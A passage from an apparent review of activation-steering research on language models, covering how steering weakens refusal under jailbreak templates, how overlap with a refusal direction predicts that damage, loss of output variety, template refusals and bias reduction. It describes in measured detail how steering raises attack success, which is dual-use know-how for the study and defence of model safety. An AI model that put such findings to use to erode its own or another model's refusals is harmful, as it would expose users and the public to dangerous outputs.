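Steering lowered the safety score on jailbreak prompts in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. On ordinary harmful requests, the score changed by between −10 and +5 points across the five methods. A developer who tested Gemma only on ordinary requests would conclude that steering had made it slightly safer. Including harmful requests in the training examples offered little protection, since leaving them out gave similar results.

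A simple model shows how a loss can stay hidden. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a score w·h is above zero, where h is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

An ordinary harmful request might have a score of 5. If steering lowers it by 2, the score is 3 and the model still refuses. A jailbreak prompt without steering might lower the score by 4, to 1, and the model still refuses. With both, the score is −1 and the model answers. Steering has reduced the safety margin, but a test with only ordinary harmful requests would show no change in refusals. Steering that lowered the score by 6 would make the model answer ordinary harmful requests too, which may be what happened with Xiong and colleagues' vectors.

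Goyal and Daumé found some support for this explanation in the activations. At the last token, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than the same harmful requests without one. A vector that pushes harmless-looking activations towards an answer would therefore push these too. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had failed to recognise the harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model is going to refuse more than whether the request is harmful.

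Steering also had side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. With no passage, accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 7 percentage points. When the researchers added a passage on a related but irrelevant subject, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points compared with the unsteered model. For example, a question about who won the 1994 American college basketball championship might come with a sentence about the 1996 winner. Steering had made the models rely on passages in general, which a test without misleading passages would not have revealed.

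In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested a wider variety of behaviours. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a concern for survival. They measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. They sent the requests either unaltered or in one of two simple templates that make it harder for a model to word a refusal.

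Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Most of the effect appeared when requests were placed in attack templates. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average absolute change was 3.3 points on unaltered requests, and 20.6 and 15.6 points with the two templates. In Llama 2 7B, it was 1.5 points on unaltered requests, and 2.8 and 4.9 with the templates. In the smallest Qwen model, however, the changes were no larger with the templates.

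It was hard to predict a vector's effect from its name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, or towards coordinating with other AI systems, made them harder to attack. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

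### Whether overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A vector that points partly against the refusal direction lowers refusal as a side effect, and one that points partly along it raises refusal. To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and each of the nine vectors. They measured a vector's effect on safety as

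slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

If 10% of attacks succeed at strength −1.5 and 40% at 1.5, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of strength.

Vectors more similar to the refusal direction had lower slopes. With one of the two attack templates, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the smallest Qwen model showed no relationship (0.15). With the other template and with unaltered requests, the correlations ranged from −0.78 to −0.99 across all six models.

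Ong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. If the explanation held in their data, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction would correlate positively with how much it raised refusal. The correlations in their three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, none clearly different from zero. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive correlation. They conclude that low similarity to a safety direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

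The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, four Qwen2.5 models (3B to 32B) | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Vectors compared | 9, from multiple-choice questions about traits and AI risk | 46 to 51, from prompt pairs about ways of helping users |
| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, with and without attack templates | 96 mixed prompts, 16 of them borderline-harmful |
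| Outcome | Share of requests that led to a harmful answer | Strictness of refusal, scored by a judge |

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies used Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, Li and colleagues' correlation was −0.92 when they used the attack template. With only nine vectors, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.98 to −0.66, but it still implies a strong positive relationship with refusal. Ong and colleagues' interval for the same model runs from −0.39 to 0.19. The attacks can't fully explain the difference either, because Li and colleagues' correlation in the same model was just as strong, at −0.96, on unaltered harmful requests.

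The outcome measure is a more likely cause. Ong and colleagues averaged the refusal score over all their prompts, and most of these, such as a request to book a flight, give a model little reason to refuse. Even the borderline set contains harmless questions. Their score also counts heavy caveats as strictness, so a vector that makes answers more elaborate could raise it without causing any refusals. They say that they did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

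The vectors may matter as well. Li and colleagues' nine vectors fell into two groups, one pointing along the refusal direction and one against it. Two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within each group. Many of Ong and colleagues' vectors concern style or teaching, and may overlap with refusal too little to affect it. The refusal directions probably differed too. Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own vector for strict refusal, which comes from prompts that encourage or discourage refusing rather than from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They also steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, while Li and colleagues steered it at layer 19. Running both sets of vectors on the same harmful requests would show which of these differences is responsible.

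Li and colleagues' results suggest that overlap with one direction explains only part of the damage. When they removed the overlapping part from the vectors before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The removed direction may have been too narrow, since the published abstract of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* refers to a "latent subspace of refusal behaviour", which could have several dimensions. A workshop paper listed by MCML, a German research centre for machine learning, reports that removing a single direction found by optimisation restores much more of the lost safety. Later layers could also cause what remains of a vector to reduce refusal again.

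Steering may weaken safety even when the vector barely overlaps with the refusal direction. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors did this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly always close to a right angle with the refusal direction. A vector that points clearly against that direction is a good reason to expect weaker safety, but the steered model still needs testing on harmful requests, with and without attacks, when the similarity is near zero.

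## Loss of variety in steered text

Steering can also make a model's answers more alike, which matters most to people who use it to generate ideas or training data. Few studies have measured this effect, and their results conflict.

### Why a constant push can narrow the output

Entropy measures how uncertain the choice of the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

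H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 when the model always picks the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If three tokens have equal scores and steering raises the score of one of them, that token becomes more likely than the others and entropy falls.

| Rise in the first token's score | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 bits |
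| 2 | 79%, 11%, 11% | 0.96 bits |
| 4 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.26 bits |

A push of the same kind can also increase entropy. If two tokens have scores of 0 and 3, the model picks the higher-scoring one 95% of the time and the entropy is 0.28 bits. Raising the lower score by 3 makes the tokens equally likely, which gives 1 bit. Raising the same token's score by another 3 returns the entropy to 0.28 bits, with that token now at 95%. Entropy rises until the push has cancelled the model's original preference, then falls as the push creates a new one.

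Steering can also make answers to different prompts more alike. Suppose a model gives three tokens scores of 2, 0 and 0 after one prompt, and 0, 2 and 0 after another. The most likely token is different for each prompt, with a probability of 79% in both cases. If steering raises the third token's score by 4, the model produces that token 87% of the time after either prompt. The entropy of the two prompts' pooled outputs falls from 1.38 to 0.70 bits.

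These illustrations are simplified, since a real steering vector changes thousands of scores at once, by amounts that depend on the prompt. The extreme case still applies to real models, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the prompt stops mattering as the strength grows without limit. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern from changing a single number in the output of one attention head. As the researchers increased the push from 10 to 100,000, the model's next-token probabilities moved steadily towards a fixed distribution. Pushing on a different number led to a different distribution, and the two distributions grew further apart as the strength rose.

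### How researchers measure variety

Four common measures of variety work on the wording of the text.

| Measure | Calculation | Sign of low variety |
|---|---|---|
| MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) | Average number of words a text runs before the share of different words drops to 0.72 | Low value |
| Compression ratio | Size of the text divided by its size after compression | High value |
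| n-gram diversity | Number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences | Low value |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in short word sequences between each output and the others | High value |

MTLD restarts its count each time the share of distinct words falls to 0.72, so a long text doesn't score badly just for being long. Researchers apply it to one text at a time to measure sample-level diversity. The compression ratio reflects repetition because compression software replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. Researchers can measure set-level diversity by compressing many outputs together. They can also calculate n-gram diversity over a whole set, and Self-BLEU always needs several outputs.

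The two levels can give opposite impressions. Suppose three users ask for something to do at the weekend and get these answers:

- Visit the old harbour and sketch some boats.
- Visit the old harbour and sketch some birds.
- Visit the old harbour and sketch some people.

Each of the three answers has eight words and repeats none of them, so its n-gram diversity is 1, the highest possible value. Together, the answers contain 24 words, but only 10 distinct ones. Only 7 of their 15 four-word sequences are distinct, so the set has an n-gram diversity of 0.47.

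All four measures miss ideas repeated in different words. Some studies therefore measure the similarity of the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts according to their meaning. The compression ratio and n-gram diversity also depend on length, because a longer text has more chances for repetition.

### Variety falls as the strength rises

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the loss of variety most directly. They wanted to train detectors that flag bad answers from language models. Well-trained models seldom give bad answers, so examples are scarce, and steering is one way to produce more.

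They steered towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied text or adding unsupported claims to it). For each concept, they made vectors from 128 contrastive pairs using four methods: CAA, CAA with the vector scaled to length one, a linear probe, and a recursive feature machine (a more elaborate classifier). They added the vectors at every layer of two models, OLMo-2 7B and 32B, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. In each of the 320 resulting settings, the model wrote one answer of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

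Deshpande and colleagues then correlated steering strength with each measure. Higher strengths brought out more of the target concept and made the text less coherent, as in earlier work. Set-level diversity, measured by the inverse of the compression ratio, fell with strength in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the 7B model, where set-level diversity rose with strength (correlation 0.73). Sample-level diversity, measured by MTLD, also fell in seven of the eight combinations, the exception being toxicity in the 32B model. These correlations were weaker, and were close to zero for unfaithfulness and toxicity.

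Deshpande and colleagues conclude that set-level diversity suffers more than sample-level diversity, but the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A correlation measures how steadily one quantity falls as another rises, not how far it falls, so a small but steady decline can give −0.93. The set-level correlations also contain less noise. Each MTLD correlation uses 1,000 answers, which differ for many reasons besides steering, while each set-level correlation uses only ten numbers, one per strength, each combining 100 answers. If the decline were linear, averaging the MTLD scores at each strength first would turn a correlation of −0.30 into about −0.95. The near-zero MTLD correlations for unfaithfulness and toxicity are harder to explain this way, so the difference between the two levels is probably real for those concepts.

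Ten is also a small number of points for a correlation, and the eight figures are averages over the four methods, whose results sometimes differed. For hallucination in the 7B model, for example, the vectors from recursive feature machines gave a positive correlation of 0.38.

Answer length also affects how varied the answers appear. As steering strength rose, the 32B model's answers grew longer, which by itself makes a set compress better and look less varied. The 7B model's answers mostly grew shorter, which has the opposite effect. To limit this bias, Deshpande and colleagues cut the answers in each set to the set's median length. Their description suggests they did this separately at each strength, in which case sets of longer answers were still longer after the cut. Length may therefore exaggerate the loss of variety in the 32B model and hide some of it in the 7B model, where the exception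 occurred.

The 32B model did worse overall than the 7B model. Deshpande and colleagues combined success, coherence and MTLD in a harmonic mean, which was lower for the 32B model in 14 of the 16 combinations of concept and method. The 7B model scored statistically significantly higher in eight combinations, and the 32B model did in two. The comparison covers only two models from one family, so it is little evidence about the effect of model size in general.

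Deshpande and colleagues point out that training a language model to be an assistant also makes its outputs more similar to one another, while the text within each output stays varied. They suggest that steering may have this effect for a similar reason, but they didn't test the idea.

### Detectors trained on steered text

Deshpande and colleagues tested whether the steered answers were useful by training detectors on them. They took an existing set of good and bad answers, replaced the bad ones with steered text from the 7B model, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B to tell the two kinds apart. They then tested the detectors on real, unsteered answers. For comparison, they also trained detectors on the original bad answers and on bad answers they obtained by prompting.

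The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad answer as worse than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, the table gives the best of 28 runs per concept, with four methods each tried at seven strengths.

| Concept | Original bad answers | Prompted | Best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
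|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of these 112 runs. The researchers did 24 more runs with steering at a single layer, and steering beat prompting in 12 of them. The combined total is 41 of 136 runs, or 30%. The additional runs raised the share because they were all on unfaithfulness, the concept on which steering worked best.

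The best steering run beat prompting for three of the four concepts. For hallucination, the lead was only 0.002, which could easily be luck because it comes from the best of 28 runs. Steering was clearly useful for unfaithfulness, where most runs beat prompting, and sometimes useful for sycophancy.

Steering too strongly could make the resulting text much worse for training a detector. With ordinary CAA vectors for hallucination, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.988 at steering strength 0.4 to 0.653 at 0.7. Text that showed more of the target concept also tended to make worse training data. For unfaithfulness, the correlation between steering success and AUROC was −0.57.

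It is less clear how much of this is due to lost variety. Deshpande and colleagues looked for a score that could predict, before training, how well a detector would perform. The usual score combines steering success with coherence. For unfaithfulness, its correlation with the detector's AUROC was −0.05, and adding a diversity measure raised this to between 0.10 and 0.27. For sycophancy, the correlation was 0.38 without diversity and 0.35 to 0.43 with it. These gains are small, and they come from 28 runs per concept. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for unfaithfulness, with a correlation of 0.60. In the single-layer runs, the score that included diversity reached 0.62 to 0.65, but those runs covered only one concept and one method. The evidence suggests that variety is worth checking when steering is used to produce training data, but not that it matters more than coherence.

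### Recycled phrases that a loop detector misses

Text can also lose variety within a single answer without falling into an obvious loop. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how steering with sparse autoencoder features at different strengths affects a model's style. They first checked the text with a typical detector, which flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row.

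They then measured word variety in the same text. For each answer, they calculated the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) and compared it with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. They counted an answer as intact if it never repeated a five-word sequence and its type-token ratio was above 0.60.

| Steering | Flagged by the loop detector | Word variety relative to unsteered text | Intact answers |
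|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one feature | 0% | 0.46 | 12 of 96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features together | 0% | 0.35 | None |
| Gemma 2 2B, one feature | 0% | 0.98 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one feature | 0% | 1.09 | 83% |

The Qwen feature in the first row seemed to represent statements such as "I don't have feelings". Steering with it reduced the share of answers with such disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and gave the model a contemplative voice. But in most answers the model kept repeating the same phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination, which the loop detector did not catch. Without steering, 89 of 96 answers were intact.

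The other two models show that steering can change a style without this damage. Steering raised the share of Gemma's answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as usual. The size of the steering vector doesn't obviously explain the difference. In the three single-feature cases, the vector was 32% as long as the average activation in the prompt for Qwen, 26% for Gemma and 29% for Llama.

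The direction of the push had a large effect in Llama. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed against the feature at a higher strength, the output kept only 27% of its normal word variety on everyday tasks such as writing a recipe. A random push of the same size left 90%. In Qwen, a strong push against a feature and a random push each left 65%.

Measuring perplexity wouldn't solve the problem, since recycled phrases are as easy to predict as loops. A steering experiment needs both a loop detector and a measure of word variety, because broken text can contain many different words. When the researchers suppressed one set of three unrelated features in Qwen, the loop detector flagged 54% of the answers, yet their word variety was 17% above normal.

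Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the audit's thresholds for an intact answer by inspection and did not compare them with human judgements. Their vectors came from sparse autoencoders, and nobody has shown that text steered with difference-of-means vectors reuses phrases as often.

### Steering that makes text more varied

In several experiments, steering increased variety. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six models a psychological test that involves listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. The unsteered models kept giving the same words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families.

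Schapiro and colleagues made CAA vectors by contrasting each model's highest-scoring quarter of answers with its lowest-scoring quarter. Steering with these vectors cut the share of the ten favourites to 18.9% and raised vocabulary entropy by 0.58 bits, or 7%. Their own method, which changes selected weights instead of activations, cut the share to about 15%.

The vectors also made answers somewhat more varied on two tasks they weren't made for. When the models suggested unusual uses for a brick, paperclip or fork, the similarity between answers from the same model fell by 6.6%. When they invented challenges for a game show, it fell by 3.0%. Although the steered answers differed more from one another, human raters didn't reliably find them more original.

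The results depended on the choice of contrastive examples. Schapiro and colleagues also tried CAA vectors made from instructions, such as "Surprise me" against "Be precise". Models steered with these vectors scored at the 88th percentile of human scores on the word test on average, no better than with prompting, compared with the 94th percentile for vectors made from scored answers.

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used steering to generate training data in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. They tested two kinds of vector on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language vector was the average activation on texts in the target language minus the average on texts in the other ten. The quality vector contrasted texts written by people with versions of those texts machine-translated into another language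 and back.

When the prompt contained no examples, steering generally made the data more varied, especially in the smaller models and at early layers, with Gemma 2 27B the main exception. Classifiers trained on the steered data usually did better too. Steering with the quality vector at an early layer improved on unsteered data in 98% of cases when the researchers tuned the strength for each case, and in 80% when they used one strength per model and layer.

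Results were more mixed when the prompt already contained examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language vector at an early layer raised the variety of three-letter sequences by 43%, while the quality vector at a middle layer lowered it by 18%. The measures also gave conflicting results in Llama 3.1 70B, where the language vector at an early layer reduced the variety of letter sequences by 30% but increased the average distance between embeddings by 44%.

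Some of the added variety may be noise. A judge model rated the steered data slightly lower on fluency, use of the right language and match to the requested label. All three ratings fell by about 10% when the language vector was applied at an early layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The better classifiers show that the data was still useful.

### Pushing parallel answers apart

Steering can also aim at variety directly. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, describe a method called STARS that generates several answers to one prompt in parallel and gives each answer its own steering vector. At every token, it looks for the vectors that solve

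maximise det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = αI

The columns of H are the current activations of the parallel answers, and the columns of V are their steering vectors. The determinant is the squared volume spanned by the steered activations, so it is larger when they point in different directions. The condition on V makes the steering vectors equally long and perpendicular to one another. The set of such matrices is called a Stiefel manifold. Solving the full problem at every token would take too long, so STARS uses a one-step approximation that comes within about 2% of the best value in 3% of the time.

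Suppose two parallel answers have activations of (3, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to both. If that vector is (0, 0, 6), the similarity rises to 0.99. Adding different vectors, (0, 0, 2) to the first and (0, 2, 0) to the second, lowers the similarity to 0.59.

Zhu and colleagues first had models write 20 tests for each program in a set. They measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. Gemma 1.1 2B's tests covered 5.4% of the lines with ordinary random sampling and 34.8% with STARS. Qwen3-1.7B's coverage rose from 60.0% to 91.1%.

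Coverage depends on whether tests run as well as on how varied they are, because a test that fails to run covers little. STARS raised the share of Qwen's tests with valid syntax from 18% to 72%, which could account for much of its gain in coverage. For Gemma, that share fell from 90% to 80%, so valid syntax can't explain the higher coverage. However, the share of Gemma's tests that ran without errors rose slightly, from 1.0% to 3.8%.

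On a second task, generating scientific ideas, a judge model scored the number and variety of the ideas from 0 to 10. The benefit of STARS depended on temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random as it increases. For Qwen2.5-3B, STARS raised the score from 5.42 to 5.81 at a temperature of 1.0, and from 2.68 to 5.09 at 0.2, where ordinary sampling gives much the same answer each time.

SPREAD, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, recalculates the vectors at only four points in the answer and does not require them to be at right angles. Khanh, Zhu and colleagues tested it on three sets of mathematics problems, using two models of 1.5 billion parameters, in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025). A judge model counted how many different approaches the parallel solutions took. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, SPREAD raised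 the count for the mathematics model from 3.5 to 6.6 at a temperature of 0.8. It made almost no difference on the two larger sets, which had 500 and 675 problems.

The AIME24 result is doubtful for another reason. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.4 produced 6.2 approaches, about as many as SPREAD. Lower temperatures normally give less variety, so the low count at 0.8 may be a fluke caused by the small problem set or the judge.

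### What decides whether variety rises or falls

The experiments differ in the vector they added and in which answers they compared.

| Study | Vector | Answers compared | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | One for each unwanted concept | One answer to each of 100 prompts | Mostly fell |
| Schapiro and colleagues | One, from high- and low-scoring word lists | Many answers to the same task | Rose |
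| Cegin and colleagues | One for a language or for human-like writing | Many examples for the same label | Mostly rose without examples in the prompt |
| Zhu and colleagues | A different one for each answer | Parallel answers to the same prompt | Rose |

The effect of steering on variety depends most obviously on its aim. A vector for sycophancy pushes every answer towards the same kind of content. The vector from the word test pushes towards whatever distinguishes a model's more wide-ranging lists from its predictable ones. STARS has no target content and only moves the answers away from one another.

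Steering with a constant vector can move a model away from its habits as well as towards a new one, so it doesn't always narrow the output. Schapiro and colleagues and Cegin and colleagues added one constant vector to every answer, and variety usually rose. Zhu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that existing steering methods are built for convergence because they push an answer in a fixed direction.

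The effect of steering therefore depends on the starting distribution. The unsteered models in the word test strongly favoured a few words, like the model in the two-token example, so steering away from those words could increase entropy substantially. STARS helped most at low temperatures, which also concentrate the output. In the experiments by Cegin and colleagues, steering helped less when the prompt contained examples, perhaps because the examples had already moved the model in the same direction as the vector.

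Steering is also more likely to increase measured variety when the answers compared all come from the same prompt, because those answers start out similar. Deshpande and colleagues compared answers to 100 different prompts, which differ in subject even without steering. Adding the same concept to all of these answers gives them something in common, as in the example where two prompts end up with the same most likely token. The same vector could therefore make repeated answers to one prompt more varied and answers to different prompts more alike. Testing this would require measuring variety in both cases with the same vector, the same steering strengths and answers of equal length.

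## Stock phrases, template refusals and social stereotypes

Stereotyped output can mean text that follows a fixed pattern, such as answers that all begin with the same word, or text that repeats stereotypes about social groups. Evidence about one kind is not evidence about the other, because either can occur alone. A model that refused every question about nurses with the same sentence would be following a fixed pattern without repeating a social stereotype. A model could also write a thousand differently worded stories in which every nurse is a woman, and measures of set-level diversity based on wording could miss that stereotype.

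### A gain that a single word reproduces

When steering makes a model start every answer the same way, the opening itself may cause the change in results. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models to solve mathematical word problems step by step. Xie computed the difference-of-means vector by comparing problems preceded by worked examples with the same problems alone. With this vector, Gemma-2-9B kept starting its answers with "First".

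Xie then switched steering off and put "First" in the prompt instead. In a second comparison, Xie paired a sparse autoencoder feature with the word "to". The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, and SVAMP, a set of simpler ones.

| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Difference of means | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| "First" in the prompt | 58.2% | 57.4% |
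| Sparse autoencoder feature | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| "to" in the prompt | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Opening the response with the word "First" reproduced the vector's large gain on GSM8K and also its loss on SVAMP. The vector most likely helps mainly by producing that word. After "First", the most natural continuation is a list of steps, which the model could already carry out. If so, steering triggered an existing ability rather than improving the model's reasoning, though gains from other reasoning vectors may have other causes.

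Similar totals don't prove that the vector and the word work in the same way, because the model might have solved different problems in each case. A stronger test would steer the model while preventing it from writing "First". The lenient scoring, which counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, doesn't explain the match, because the vector and the word also scored about the same (53.4% and 53.9%) when only the last number counted.

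A constant push along a feature could produce a different fixed pattern, "Since Since Since". To avoid this, Xie reduced the strength with each token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the tokens generated so far, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 400 at the first token, 79 at the second and 5 at the fifth. The feature therefore acts mostly on the first few words, and much of its effect on the final answer must pass through the text that follows from them.

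A steering vector can do more than make a model open its answers with a stock word. When Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to write JSON, every answer began with "fastjson" and 97.6% passed the format test. Putting "fastjson" in the prompt worked less well than steering.

### Refusals that follow a template

Refusals often follow a fixed pattern too. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) define a template refusal as a short stock reply with little or no explanation, such as "I can't answer that". They collected typical wordings from Llama 3.1's answers and found that existing safety steering methods often produced them.

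Even without steering, most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals offered neither an explanation nor a safe alternative. The model refused 93% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but only 13% of its answers were refusals that included either one. CAST, which adds a refusal vector when a request looks harmful, raised the refusal rate to 100% and lowered the share of answers that refused with an explanation or alternative to 11%.

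Kwon and colleagues wanted the model to keep refusing but then say something useful. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and a refusal vector, and average it over all layers. Steer only if the average is above zero.
2. Add two vectors. The refusal vector contrasts harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. The alternative vector contrasts explained refusals with bare ones, minus any part that lies along the refusal vector.
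3. Weaken the refusal vector and strengthen the alternative vector as the answer gets longer.

For Llama, the strengths at token i are

refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The answer begins with strengths of 1.5 and 1.0. They are 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128, and 0 and 2 at token 512, the maximum length.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on 1,345 harmful requests from four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. "Alternative" in the table includes explanations of why a request is harmful.

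| Model and steering | Answers with an alternative | Unsafe share of these | Answers with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

Llama gave far more useful answers but became less safe. Unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% of all answers to about 13% (the product of the first two columns). The refusal vector limited this loss of safety. With the alternative vector alone, the model answered a request for an exploit with a toy example of an attack on a login system. Qwen already offered alternatives in most of its refusals, so the method had little to improve, and it made the result slightly worse.

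With the gradual shift from the refusal vector to the alternative vector, 80% to 96% of answers on two benchmarks both refused and offered an alternative. When the researchers instead used only the refusal vector for the first sentence and then switched to the alternative vector, 11% to 12% did. A bare refusal is often one sentence long, so the model may have stopped before the alternative vector took effect.

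The measured drop in safety depends partly on which model judges the answers. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters on 98% of a sample of 200 answers, but GPT-4o mini flagged about twice as many answers as unsafe as GPT-4o did. By GPT-4o mini's count, 51.9% of Llama's steered answers contained a safe alternative, still well above the 29.9% for the best competing method.

A much simpler approach produced helpful refusals at least as often as steering. Kwon and colleagues had Llama answer normally, detected bare refusals with a list of phrases, and asked the model to rewrite them with a safe guideline. On JailbreakBench, 87% of the answers both refused and offered an alternative, compared with 81% for steering. Steering is faster, however, because the rewriting approach required an average of 1.6 model calls per request.

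The steered answers may also follow a template. Kwon and colleagues describe a typical answer that opens with "I can't provide" and continues with "However, I can provide information on". They measured whether answers contained an alternative, not how similar the answers were, so the method may have replaced a short stock reply with a longer, more useful stock reply.

### Reducing stereotypes about social groups

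Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering against social bias, using 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic measured bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. A typical question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The possible answers are the older person, the younger person and "cannot be determined". Half of the questions include enough information to identify the person, and for the rest the correct answer is "cannot be determined".

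At moderate strengths, two features with labels about neutrality and multiple perspectives lowered bias scores for all nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and appearance. But raising the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts in which they are active, and these labels don't show what adding a feature does.

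In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B, each for one kind of bias, from 300 pairs of BBQ questions and answers. Steering raised average accuracy on new BBQ questions from 52% to 65%, compared with 61% when the prompt asked for fair and unbiased answers. On CLEAR-Bias, which adds jailbreak techniques to questions about social groups, steering raised the share of non-stereotyped answers by 8.3 percentage points.

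The benefit was smaller on a third benchmark, StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones. The average score rose by one point, and the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5. Since the vectors came from BBQ, some of the larger gain on that benchmark may be due to the vectors fitting its format.

Steering has also reduced stereotypes in free text. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, gave Mistral 7B 150 prompts designed to bring out stereotypes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 10. Steering lowered the average rating from 7.1 to 2.2 for race, from 6.5 to 4.3 for gender and from 6.3 to 3.2 for religion. Asking for a fair answer in the prompt lowered the ratings less, to 5.0, 4.5 and 4.8.

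One of their examples shows how steering could replace a social stereotype with a template refusal. Asked for a story about a stereotypical black man, the unsteered model described an intimidating figure from inner-city Chicago. The steered model wrote no story and explained instead that stereotypes are harmful. This response removes the social stereotype, but it would be a template refusal if the model gave it to every such prompt. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether the model gave this kind of response or wrote a story with a less stereotyped character.

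### Lower bias scores from fewer answers

Multiple-choice scores have a related problem, because a model can look less biased by choosing "cannot be determined" more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is a product:

score = r × (2p − 1)

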